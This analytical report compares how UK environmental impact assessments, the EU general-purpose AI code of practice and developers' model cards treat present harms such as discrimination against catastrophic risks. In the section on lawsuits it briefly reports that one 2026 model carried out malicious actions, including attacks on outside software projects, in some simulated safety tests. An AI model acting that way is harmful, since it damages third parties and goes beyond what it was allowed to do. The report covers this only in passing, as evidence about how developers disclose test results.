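The assessor then groups hazards that lead to the same outcome. For a road accident, it doesn't matter much whether the obstacle was a deer or a dumped fridge, so one entry can cover both. For each group, the assessor describes the reasonable worst case, which is a severe version of the event that isn't highly implausible. This limits how extreme a scenario the assessor has to consider, which the American worst-case rule didn't do. Deciding what counts as highly implausible still takes judgement, and a developer has an interest in excluding more scenarios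 on that ground.

The last steps are to judge how likely that outcome is with the existing safeguards, and to add more if they aren't enough. The estimate can be in words. In one of IEMA's sample entries, tunnelling makes the ground sink, which damages the buildings above. Construction rules already require designers to assess that risk, so according to the entry, no further measures are necessary.

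Much of the work consists of referring to existing studies. The directive allows developers to reuse risk assessments made under other laws, and IEMA recommends a new one only if the information isn't available elsewhere. This should keep the cost down, but it also means that the chapter may add little. IEMA does not expect assessments to find significant remaining risks. One of the primer's frequently asked questions is whether the exercise will just become box-ticking. The answer given is mainly that approaches will vary because projects and local authorities differ, which doesn't really address the question.

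The primer's examples give a better answer, because they show what happens when an outside body can reject the developer's reasons. The assessors of a road scheme in Cornwall scoped the topic out on the grounds that the amount and type of traffic would hardly change. But at Luton, Heathrow and Gatwick airports, the Planning Inspectorate, which examines major projects in England, wanted more evidence before it would let the developers drop particular risks. For the Sizewell C nuclear power station, it warned that other technical studies might not contain enough information, even though nuclear plants have their own safety regime. It wanted the assessment to consider accidents at similar plants in the UK and abroad, the kind of evidence that American regulators had failed to take seriously before the Deepwater Horizon spill. IEMA chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how often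 developers scope the topic out or how often the Inspectorate objects.

"Major" can also mean something much smaller than the catastrophes in the AI debate. For a section of the High Speed 2 railway, the threshold was a single death or permanent injury, or lasting environmental damage. IEMA notes that safety specialists might consider this threshold low, but that a higher one would have been hard to defend because the public consultation was sensitive. A question about mass casualties should be easier to exclude at the scoping stage than one with this threshold.

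### What later studies measured

Nobody seems to have published data on how often assessors exclude accidents and disasters from assessments, what covering the topic costs, or whether other chapters became less detailed after 2017. Cost data is lacking partly because, under the law, governments are asked to report the average cost of assessments where they have the data, but not to break it down by topic.

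Even data on the total cost of an assessment are incomplete. In the European Commission's *Collection of information and data on the implementation of the revised Environmental Impact Assessment* (2024), only 13 of 30 national and regional respondents could estimate what developers pay. Greece estimated €20,000 for a full assessment, and Denmark estimated between €130,000 and €400,000. Other changes would also complicate a comparison of assessments before and after the requirement. Poland, for example, reported about 1,100 assessments a year for 2017 to 2022, compared with roughly 4,000 a year in an earlier survey for 2005 to 2008, although the two surveys used different questions.

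The most useful evidence on content comes from Poland. Markiewicz (2025), in *Consideration of Major Accidents and Disasters in Environmental Impact Assessment Reports*, compared eight reports on natural gas pipelines, three from before the new rule took effect there in January 2017 and five from after. She recorded page counts, among other things.

| Year of report | Pages on accidents and disasters | Pages on social conflicts | Pages in total |
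|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3 | 3 | 383 |
| 2011 | 4 | 3 | 351 |
| 2016 | 3 | 3 | 452 |
| 2019 | 15 | 3 | 344 |
| 2019 | 3 | 2 | 493 |
| 2019 | 18 | 2 | 428 |
| 2020 | 3 | 4 | 387 |
| 2021 | 3 | 1 | 304 |

The average chapter on accidents grew from about three pages to about eight, but two reports account for the whole increase. The other three later reports have three pages each, much like the earlier ones. Without the accident chapters, the average report had 392 pages before the rule and 383 after it. That drop is tiny compared with the differences between individual reports, so the figures are no real evidence that other topics lost space. They are also very weak evidence against it, because there are only eight reports, the pipelines vary in length, and a chapter can get worse without getting shorter.

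The chapters on social conflicts, which cover matters such as residents' fears about accidents and damage to their land, did get slightly shorter on average. But the shortest, at one page, is in a report with only three pages on accidents, so a growing accident chapter can't explain why it is so short.

Markiewicz was more concerned about quality. The later reports contained more detail overall, and three of the five gave extended accident statistics. Yet none of the eight assessed risk by combining the probability of an accident with its consequences. All said that accidents were very improbable, and none identified nearby industrial sites that could pose a major hazard to the pipeline. The danger was plausible, since a pipeline explosion in Poland in 2013 had killed two people and burned 12 buildings.

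Requiring a chapter on disasters evidently doesn't ensure that anyone will make even a rough estimate of the risk, although the data and methods exist. Markiewicz cites a recent European average of 0.101 pipeline failures a year for every 1,000 km. At that rate, a 100 km pipeline would have about one failure a century, or roughly a 40% chance of at least one in 50 years. A leak causes a fire only if it ignites, so the chance of deaths is lower, but an assessor could estimate that too. *Study of Major-Accident Risk Assessment Techniques in the Environmental Impact Assessment Process* (Fuentes-Bargues et al., 2020) identifies five suitable techniques from a standard list of 45.

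### What AI assessors could borrow

The primer's procedure for scoping out would work on an AI form with few changes. If the parking-appeals software can only sort letters into three piles, for example, there is no path from it to a mass-casualty event, and the official can explain that in a sentence. If it includes a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, and the public can type anything into it, there may be a path. The official would then have to find out what the model can do, or restrict access to it. Without the rule about uncertainty, an official who knew nothing about the model could scope the topic out most easily.

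IEMA's second ground for leaving the topic out, that existing safeguards already cover it, is much riskier to accept for AI. A pipeline developer who claims that existing rules cover an explosion can cite minimum distances, design standards and decades of failure statistics. Few AI systems have anything comparable, and past performance is a poor guide when a new model can do things the last one couldn't. An AI assessor who relies on existing safeguards should therefore have to name the test or control and show that it applies to the model being assessed.

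The primer's exclusion of events that are both likely and severe doesn't suit AI assessments well either. It makes sense for a railway or an airport because an authority can refuse permission to build. Many organisations that use AI don't need anyone's permission, so if a form left out the most likely disasters, there might be nobody to prevent them.

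## The EU code for general-purpose AI: which risks must be assessed

The EU's environmental law added disasters to an assessment that already covered ordinary harms, whereas its code of practice for general-purpose AI listed both kinds of risk from the start. The first two drafts required companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models to assess large-scale discrimination, the main present harm on the list, as well as risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. From the third draft onwards, the code no longer required all of these companies to assess discrimination.

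### Who has to assess what

The EU AI Act requires different assessments from different organisations. Under Article 27, some deployers (organisations that use AI systems) must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm those people, and who will oversee it. They also explain what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain, and notify a national authority of the results.

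This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applications is not covered, although the Act treats such software as high-risk. The supplier has to manage the software's risks, but nobody has to assess how a particular employer's use of it could affect applicants' rights.

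Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty, under Article 55, to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others, for example because they have so many users. The definition of systemic risk has three parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
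- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the chain of firms that build on the model.

The definition therefore includes fundamental rights, but also the condition about advanced capabilities. Most of the later argument was about how to combine the two.

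Model providers have had this duty since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Deployers were due to start fundamental rights impact assessments then, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in regulated products such as machinery, so the earlier one applies to fundamental rights impact assessments. Model providers must therefore assess systemic risk for 28 months before EU law requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from anyone.

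The code tells model providers how to carry out their duty. It is voluntary, but according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it is the default way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Thirteen independent experts selected by the Commission's AI Office chaired the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

### The list in four versions

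The drafters published three drafts before the final code. In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Signatories may identify more, such as major accidents or large-scale privacy infringements |
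| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of human oversight, harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories commit to considering others, such as privacy infringements and failures of infrastructure |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Discrimination, privacy, major accidents and others are for "potential consideration" |
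| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must follow a process for identifying others, including risks to fundamental rights |

Discrimination moved to the lower tier of risks in the third draft, though some later accounts date the change to the second. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* both include large-scale discrimination among the risks that signatories commit to treating as systemic. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), "risk to non-discrimination" appears only in the lower tier. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* lists discrimination as compulsory in the second draft, and *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) also places the move in the third.

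The second draft introduced a separate list of additional risks, with an entry on fundamental rights and a mention of harm from biased models under infrastructure. Someone who read only that list could easily conclude, mistakenly, that discrimination had already moved there.

The drafters had also narrowed the item before they moved it. In the second draft it covered discrimination that resulted from a model's own tendencies and excluded intentional misuse. In comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, had asked them to broaden the item, partly by removing the words "large-scale", and to weigh the probability and severity of every risk more explicitly and on the basis of evidence. This weighing is close to the safety advocates' own formula of probability times magnitude, but CDT expected it to favour discrimination, where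 the evidence of harm is much better.

### What a risk loses in the lower tier

For each of the four compulsory risks in the third draft, a company had to define levels of risk, including one it would consider unacceptable. It also had to try to measure how close its model was to each level. For other risks, the levels were optional.

For the lower tier, the draft told signatories that they "shall" select another risk if they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Critics often called this tier voluntary, which was a slight overstatement, although the drafters also wrote in their notes of additional risks that providers "may choose to assess". Each company judged for itself whether both conditions held, so one that didn't want to assess discrimination could probably have avoided doing so without much difficulty.

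Outside experts couldn't easily correct such a decision. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the draft required external assessors to examine only the risks the company had identified, not to look for risks it had wrongly left out. The company had to document its selection in a report to the AI Office, so the Office could see what was missing. The public might not see these reports, because the third draft also weakened the commitment to publish them.

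### The drafters' reasons

In a short note under the new list, the drafters said they had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act, or other EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, dealt with them better.

A related explanation is that rights harms depend on how organisations use a model, so the firms that build and use particular systems are better placed to assess those harms. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to the Commission from groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and CDT's European office, reports this explanation and rejects it. The explanation is not explicit in the drafters' note.

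The explanation is partly convincing. Whether a biased answer does harm depends on how it is used, for example to choose a film or to refuse a loan, and a model developer can't foresee every use. A bank can compare its own loan approvals for men and women, but the developer of the underlying model can't.

However, the drafters had apparently considered this in December 2024 and kept discrimination anyway. They based the second draft's list partly on whether a model provider could meaningfully assess a risk, even if it couldn't always reduce it, and discrimination evidently passed that test. They also gave a good reason to examine the model itself, which is that one model can transfer a discriminatory pattern to many products. If a hundred firms build recruitment tools on it, each might see a small difference in its own results and put it down to chance. Only the developer can look for the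 common cause in the model and fix it there.

The argument about downstream use also applies to some risks that every signatory must still assess, such as harmful manipulation. Whether a model's persuasive ability harms anyone depends on who uses it and for what.

### Gaps in the other laws

CDT's main practical objection was that the other laws wouldn't cover the risks the code had dropped. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply only to some AI systems, and not to models. For example, a shop's chatbot could give worse answers to customers who write in a minority dialect and still not count as high-risk under the Act.

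The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users better information. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may be unable to remove a bias that comes from the model. The Act also requires checks for bias in training data, but CDT argued that these checks would help only where the same company provides both the model and the system.

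The firm might not even have the information it needs to look for bias. The third draft required model providers to document how they had tried to detect biases in their data, but it didn't require them to share that documentation with the firms that build on their models.

The other EU laws in the drafters' note have similar limits. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act regulates large gatekeeper companies and doesn't require a fundamental rights assessment. Data protection law is more relevant to privacy, but how it applies to AI models is still unsettled.

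CDT's account shows that the coverage has gaps, but not how much harm it misses. Other EU laws ban discrimination in employment and in many services even if nobody has completed an assessment. But a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs evidence, and the best evidence may be data held by the model's developer.

Lawmakers have since done roughly what the drafters recommended in one area. The 2026 amendments ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The civil society letter had called for both to be on the code's compulsory list. A ban is stronger than a duty to assess, so the victims of such images may not have lost much from the drafters' choice. Lawmakers took no similar step on discrimination, and the same amendments postponed the fundamental rights impact assessment.

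### The legislators' letter

In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the Act. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the national governments. The eight said they had never intended the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary, and asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

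They argued that the drafters had confused two tests. The first determines which models the duty covers, based on how capable a model is or how widely people use it. The second determines what the provider must then assess, which in their view includes any systemic risk to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. They said the drafters had used advanced capability, which belongs to the first test, to shorten the list of risks in the second.

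The letter is probably a good account of what the negotiators wanted. The Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports their reading less, because it first requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The letter quotes only the later part of the definition, about the kinds of harm. A court can use a preamble to interpret the articles of an EU law, but neither the preamble nor the negotiators' recollections can override those articles.

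Under the drafters' reading, it matters whether weaker models pose the same risk. Old, simple software can rank job applicants unfairly, so that risk isn't specific to the most advanced models, while detailed help with making a pathogen might be. But quite weak models can also write scam messages, and the drafters list large-scale fraud as an example of harmful manipulation. They must therefore have meant that advanced capability makes a risk considerably worse, not that it is the only cause.

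Discrimination might pass that version of the test. CDT cites research finding that larger language models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues similarly argue that advanced models still discriminate, but covertly. This suggests that the drafters needed evidence to exclude discrimination as a whole, and their note contains none. These sources don't show, however, that every form of bias gets worse with capability.

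Critics also thought the EU code was out of step with international practice. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process asks developers to address bias, discrimination and privacy, and that the AI Act's preamble took much of its language on systemic risk from that code of conduct. This complicates the claim by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that the Hiroshima process helped draw attention away from such harms.

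These objections are less independent than they look, because one connected group of people wrote most of the criticism. Laura Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office, which signed the civil society letter, and David Evan Harris also signed it. Laura Caroli worked for Benifei for ten years. These connections don't weaken their legal arguments.

### What the final code requires

The final code, which came out on 10 July 2025, kept the four compulsory risks but changed the treatment of the others. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory identifies systemic risks in two ways. It must always include the four specified risks, which are weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also go through these steps for each model:

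1. List the risks that could arise from the model and could be systemic. The list has to be based on five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk, including whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities and whether it could spread at scale.
3. Decide which of them are systemic risks from this model, and assess those further.

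The examples for the five types of risk include non-discrimination and privacy, and the code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk. This structure is much better than the third draft's because a company now has to consider fundamental rights and reach a conclusion about them. Under the third draft, the topic was only for potential consideration, so a company could ignore it.

A company can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk and do no further work on it under the final code. In effect, it can't scope out biological weapons in the same way. Scoping out discrimination would be reasonable if the company gave its reasons and somebody checked them. But unlike the IEMA primer, the code has no clear rule that an uncertain topic must stay in the assessment, and the company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before it releases a model.

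Discrimination would also get lighter treatment if a company did identify it as a risk. Signatories must define risk levels for the four specified risks, but can use other criteria for the rest if levels aren't suitable. That may be sensible, since stages of discrimination are harder to describe than stages of help with a weapon. But this flexibility also leaves the company freer to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

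### What signatories' frameworks cover

Each signatory must write a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. Many of the largest developers already had frameworks before the code was final, and these were almost entirely about catastrophe. According to the civil society letter, only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse content. Many, including Google's and Meta's, left out bias and discrimination.

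Google signed the final code in the summer of 2025, and Meta refused to. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, but not discrimination. The code may have influenced this change, since harmful manipulation is one of its four compulsory risks, but the company could have had its own reasons. OpenAI, which also signed, had published a framework in April 2025 that tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves, none of which is about fundamental rights.

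One would expect this pattern if companies mostly do what is compulsory. But it doesn't show that they stopped testing for bias, because a company can test for it under another policy. A framework also doesn't show how a company dealt with a particular model. The company's report to the AI Office might contain a careful analysis of discrimination or a single sentence dismissing it, and signatories only have to publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

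The AI Office is therefore the most important forum, in Data & Society's sense of the word. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office would have an obvious reason to question a provider that left out fundamental rights without explaining why. After two months, it is too early to tell whether the prospect of such questions will change what providers write.

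### Catastrophe or industry pressure

Present harms lost compulsory status on a list they had shared with catastrophic risks, but the catastrophic risks didn't obviously displace them. The list had no page limit or fixed number of items, and it shrank from six items to five and then four. In the second draft, the drafters merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. They didn't add a new catastrophic risk when they moved discrimination.

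The four remaining risks include present harms as well as catastrophes. In the third draft, harmful manipulation included large-scale fraud and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics. The lower tier contained the risk of major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure and the stability of the financial system, so a safety advocate worried about an AI system accidentally causing a national blackout could also have complained about the change.

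Industry pressure is a serious rival explanation. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. A voluntary code that the main companies refuse to sign isn't much use, so the drafters had a strong reason to remove whatever those companies disliked most. The civil society letter expressed fear that the drafters were under "huge pressure" to maximise the number of signatories. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues recount a workshop at which someone described a need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. The event's rules prevented them from naming the speaker, so it is unclear how much influence that person had.

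Pressure alone doesn't explain why the code dropped discrimination from its compulsory risks but kept loss of control. Companies didn't all favour the catastrophic items. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, said in *EU AI Act* that it had objected to the compulsory risks since the first draft and wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns. But most of the largest developers already had procedures for weapons and cyberattacks, so keeping those items would have meant little extra work for them. A compulsory assessment of discrimination would have meant new work and perhaps new evidence for claimants.

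The civil society letter quotes an argument for the change that fits this explanation: compliance should be as easy as possible, and many companies already used such a safety framework. If that was an important reason, earlier concern about catastrophe contributed to the result indirectly. Companies wrote their voluntary frameworks around extreme risks, the drafters built a legal code on those frameworks, and present harms lost their place because the frameworks hadn't covered them. Concern about catastrophe and industry pressure would then both have contributed, and it would be hard to say how much each did.

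Elon Musk's company xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. Copyright is a present dispute with identifiable claimants, and xAI evidently found the chapter on systemic risk easier to accept. This gives some support to the ethics scholars' suspicion about what firms prefer, but most other signatories accepted all three chapters, so the choice may reflect xAI's preferences more than the industry's.

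The drafters' criterion may matter more than either explanation for anyone designing a form. It required every item to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which put harms already common in weaker systems at a disadvantage, however well documented they were. A separate list for present harms, with its own criterion, would have avoided this. In their letter, civil society groups asked the Commission to make sure that the compulsory list included fundamental rights. They didn't ask for a separate list or for the removal of any catastrophic risk.

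The drafters received 336 responses to the second draft. Comparing these with the changes in the third would show who had asked for discrimination to be moved off the compulsory list, and why. If the requests came mainly from companies that also wanted fewer compulsory risks overall, industry pressure would be the better explanation. If they came from people who thought discrimination distracted from more extreme risks, the case that catastrophic risks draw attention away from present harms would be much stronger.

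## What AI developers report about bias and about catastrophic risk

Signatories of the EU code rarely have to publish their risk reports, so outsiders rely mainly on the documents that accompany new models, usually called model cards or system cards, to learn what developers test. A developer writes its own card and usually needs no outside approval for the release, so a card is weaker than most impact assessments. But it shows what the company chose to examine and was willing to disclose.

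*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of what these documents contain about AI's effects on society. It found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. The study didn't measure catastrophic-risk testing, so it can't show what, if anything, replaced the missing bias tests, though ethics scholars might see the decline as the dilution they feared.

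### How Reuel and colleagues scored the reports

The researchers collected the release reports for 186 models from more than 50 developers. They also found 248 sources that came out after a model's release, mostly academic studies and online leaderboards, 211 of which came entirely from outside the companies. They then looked in each source for seven topics:

- bias, stereotypes and demeaning portrayals of groups
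- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

Each topic got a score from 0 to 3. A report that didn't mention bias scored 0, and one that only stated that the developer checks for bias scored 1. A result on a named test scored 2 if the report explained little about the method, and 3 if readers could properly understand what the developer had done. For environmental costs, a developer could score 1 by giving only the type of chip and the training time, because a reader could estimate the costs from those. Two people independently scored the same 390 items and gave exactly the same score 85% of the time.

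Of the 186 release reports, 125 had nothing on bias, 154 had nothing on privacy and 171 had nothing on working conditions. Sensitive content was covered most often, but half the reports omitted it. Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outsiders' evaluations. That comparison favors the outsiders, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic but counted developers' release reports even if they ignored the topic.

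### The decline and its limits

The table combines the study's quarterly averages into yearly ones, weighted by the number of reports. It leaves out three reports from before 2021.

| Year | Reports | Bias | Unequal performance | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
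| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Environmental reporting fell furthest. The bias score also fell, but not steadily. It reached a low of 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so the rise may not be a recovery.

The scores for unequal performance have no clear trend. A model that works worse for speakers of some languages or dialects also discriminates, arguably more directly than one that repeats a stereotype. The study therefore supports the claim that developers report less about stereotypes, but not that they report less about discrimination in general.

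Part of the decline could come from a change in who releases models. American developers averaged 1.09 on bias and Chinese developers 0.25, so a growing share of Chinese models would pull the average down even if no company changed its reporting. Reuel and colleagues partly address this by following individual developers. They found that Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and they observed similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

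The scores measure how much detail developers published, not how much they tested or how well. For example, fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out about a year and a half after the model did.

For the present dispute, though, the study's biggest limit is that it excluded evaluations that developers had carried out with the UK's AI institute, METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The researchers looked at these evaluations but judged that their topics, such as biosecurity, fell outside the study. A developer that replaced its bias tests with weapons tests would therefore get the same scores as one that simply dropped its bias tests.

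### What developers said

The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked on models or evaluated them: five at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. One company employee said that bias wasn't a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said companies often run social impact evaluations only if these help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. Another interviewee thought companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact because the figures made them look bad.

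Some reasons were more technical. Several interviewees thought there were few meaningful tests for bias, partly because what counts as bias depends so much on context. Offensive content is easier to define, and an academic said that companies already treat it as a risk to their reputation. This fits the scores, which held up better for sensitive content than for bias.

In their published comments, none of the interviewees blamed catastrophic-risk tests for taking up time or money. This is weak evidence that the tests had no such effect, since the interview guide has no question about them. The interviewers recruited people through their own professional contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking for explanations. Ten interviews can suggest plausible causes but can't show how common each one is.

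### Two system cards from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 covers both bias and catastrophic risk in 193 pages. The table gives the approximate length of each part, based on starting page numbers.

| Part of the card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 12 |
| Other material on catastrophic-risk thresholds | 11 |
| Cyberattacks and safeguards against them | 16 |
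| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) | 41 |
| Child safety and mental health | 6 |
| Political bias | 3 |
| Stereotypes about social groups | 2 |
| Election integrity | 2 |
| The model's own welfare | 29 |
| General abilities | 43 |

The two pages on stereotypes give results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about age, race, sex and similar traits when it should respond that the answer is unknown. Anthropic was already using this benchmark for Claude 2 in 2023 and still uses it. Another Anthropic card covers political bias, stereotypes and elections under the same three headings, in six pages.

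Political neutrality has become more prominent. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls political even-handedness the "lens" through which the company trains and evaluates Claude for bias. Fortune (2025) connected the post with the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". In Anthropic's summary of the card for Claude Opus 4.8, the only example of progress in this area was that the model acknowledged opposing political views more often. Political bias is a real concern, but a chatbot that is perfectly fair to both parties could still give worse career advice to women. A researcher who counts pages headed "bias" would not distinguish between these two kinds of bias.

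OpenAI's cards are harder to compare because they are web pages without page numbers. The outside testers who examined GPT-4o for OpenAI in 2024 covered bias among other categories, and some had expertise in fairness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with the seven things the company considers most important about the model's safety. They include cyberattacks, resistance to manipulation and whether humans can monitor the model's reasoning, but not bias. An opening summary leaves out a great deal, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI has stopped testing for bias.

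Both companies still test for some present harms. OpenAI reports results on self-harm, eating disorders and the treatment of users under 18, and Anthropic covers child safety and mental health. If attention to catastrophic risk were simply displacing attention to present harms, these topics should have received less coverage too.

### What page counts leave out

Page counts from the Opus 5 card can support quite different conclusions, depending on which sections are compared. The sections on catastrophic-risk thresholds, cyberattacks and alignment total 80 pages, while the section on stereotypes has two. Chemical and biological weapons alone get 12 pages, compared with seven for everything under "bias and integrity". The alignment pages also include tests of whether the model invents facts, which is a present problem for anybody who relies on it.

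Length is also a poor measure of effort. A developer can run a standard bias test automatically and report the result in a table. A trial of whether a model helps novices make a weapon needs recruits, expert supervision and weeks of work, but the write-up might be no longer. Anthropic says it may skip such trials for models that aren't its most capable, so a shorter section could mean that a stronger model is already on the market. Anthropic also publishes separate reports on catastrophic risk across all its models, which don't count towards the card's length.

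The cards also have no page limit, unlike American environmental impact statements, so Anthropic could double its section on stereotypes without cutting anything else. If space were limited, the 43 pages on general abilities and the 29 on the model's welfare would have displaced material on bias as much as the pages on weapons would.

A better measure of attention is whether a result can change what the company does. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon needs extra protections, including filters and tighter security. The company applied these to Opus 5 because it couldn't confidently rule out that ability. OpenAI's safety framework required it to restrict work on Astra inside the company. By contrast, in the summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model performs about as well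 as its predecessor on bias and integrity, and mentions no score that would have required extra protections or delayed the release. By this measure, bias clearly gets less attention than catastrophic risk, but the cards don't show whether it ever got more.

### The UK institute's change of remit

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study AI risks, including social harms. Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune that the institute concentrated on threats such as chemical weapons and loss of control over AI, but also gave some attention to misinformation and bias. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

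In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was addressing those through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports attempts to reduce discrimination by AI. The institute would study the most serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility that models themselves become dangerous.

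This is probably the clearest case so far of an institution formally dropping its work on bias while keeping its work on catastrophic risk. But the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, and the examples Kyle gave, fraud and child sexual abuse, are present harms. The institute's work is now defined more by whether a harm concerns security than by whether it is present or future.

It is also unclear how much work on bias the institute had been doing. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that it had focused on security from the start. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle insisted that its work "won't change". If both men were right, the announcement made an existing priority official. If the institute had been doing substantial work on bias, somebody must have stopped it or moved it elsewhere. Kyle's letter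 doesn't include the staffing or budget figures needed to tell which is true.

Critics came from both sides of the dispute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on AI's effects on society, was one of the experts mentioned in The Independent's headline. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the power of technology companies, saw a turn towards defence and national security. The Center for AI Policy, which was mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, also warned of a potentially dangerous narrowing in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It pointed out that "security" usually implies an attacker, while "safety" also covers things that go wrong without one. Safety advocates could therefore also lose from the change if officials took the new name literally.

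According to the 2026 system cards, the institute tested Opus 5 for cyber abilities and both Opus 5 and Astra for alignment, which fits its new remit.

### Five explanations for the pattern

Competition explains much of what developers choose to report. They publish long sections on general abilities because customers compare them, and few customers seem to choose a model for its score on a stereotype test. Competition also explains the fall in environmental reporting better than attention to catastrophic risk does. Stating which chips a company used takes almost no time, so the work of testing models for biological weapons risks can't have prevented it. A company might well withhold that information to avoid helping its rivals.

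The risk of being sued probably matters too. A rejected job applicant might use a published finding of bias in court, whereas nobody can sue over an attack that took place only in a simulation. OpenAI has published at least one embarrassing result, disclosing that Astra carried out malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 simulations in one version of a test by the UK institute. Lawsuits can also encourage testing. Families have sued AI companies over teenagers' suicides, which may be one reason why the cards contain so much about self-harm and young users. Bias tests might become more common if discrimination claims against developers started to succeed.

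Politics can explain some of the silence, as the company employee admitted, and perhaps Anthropic's emphasis on even-handedness. But political pressure can't be the whole cause, because the bias score was lowest in the third quarter of 2024, before Trump returned to office, and rose during his campaign against "woke AI". Politics looks more important in the British case, where the government announced the change as a decision about national security.

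Regulation now gives companies another reason to prioritize catastrophic risk. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic refers to a separate framework for meeting its duties under California's law on advanced models and the EU code. Discrimination is not among the risks that the EU code requires companies to assess. Bias reporting began to decline before the EU finished the code, so the code can't have caused the decline, but it could still make the reporting gap permanent.

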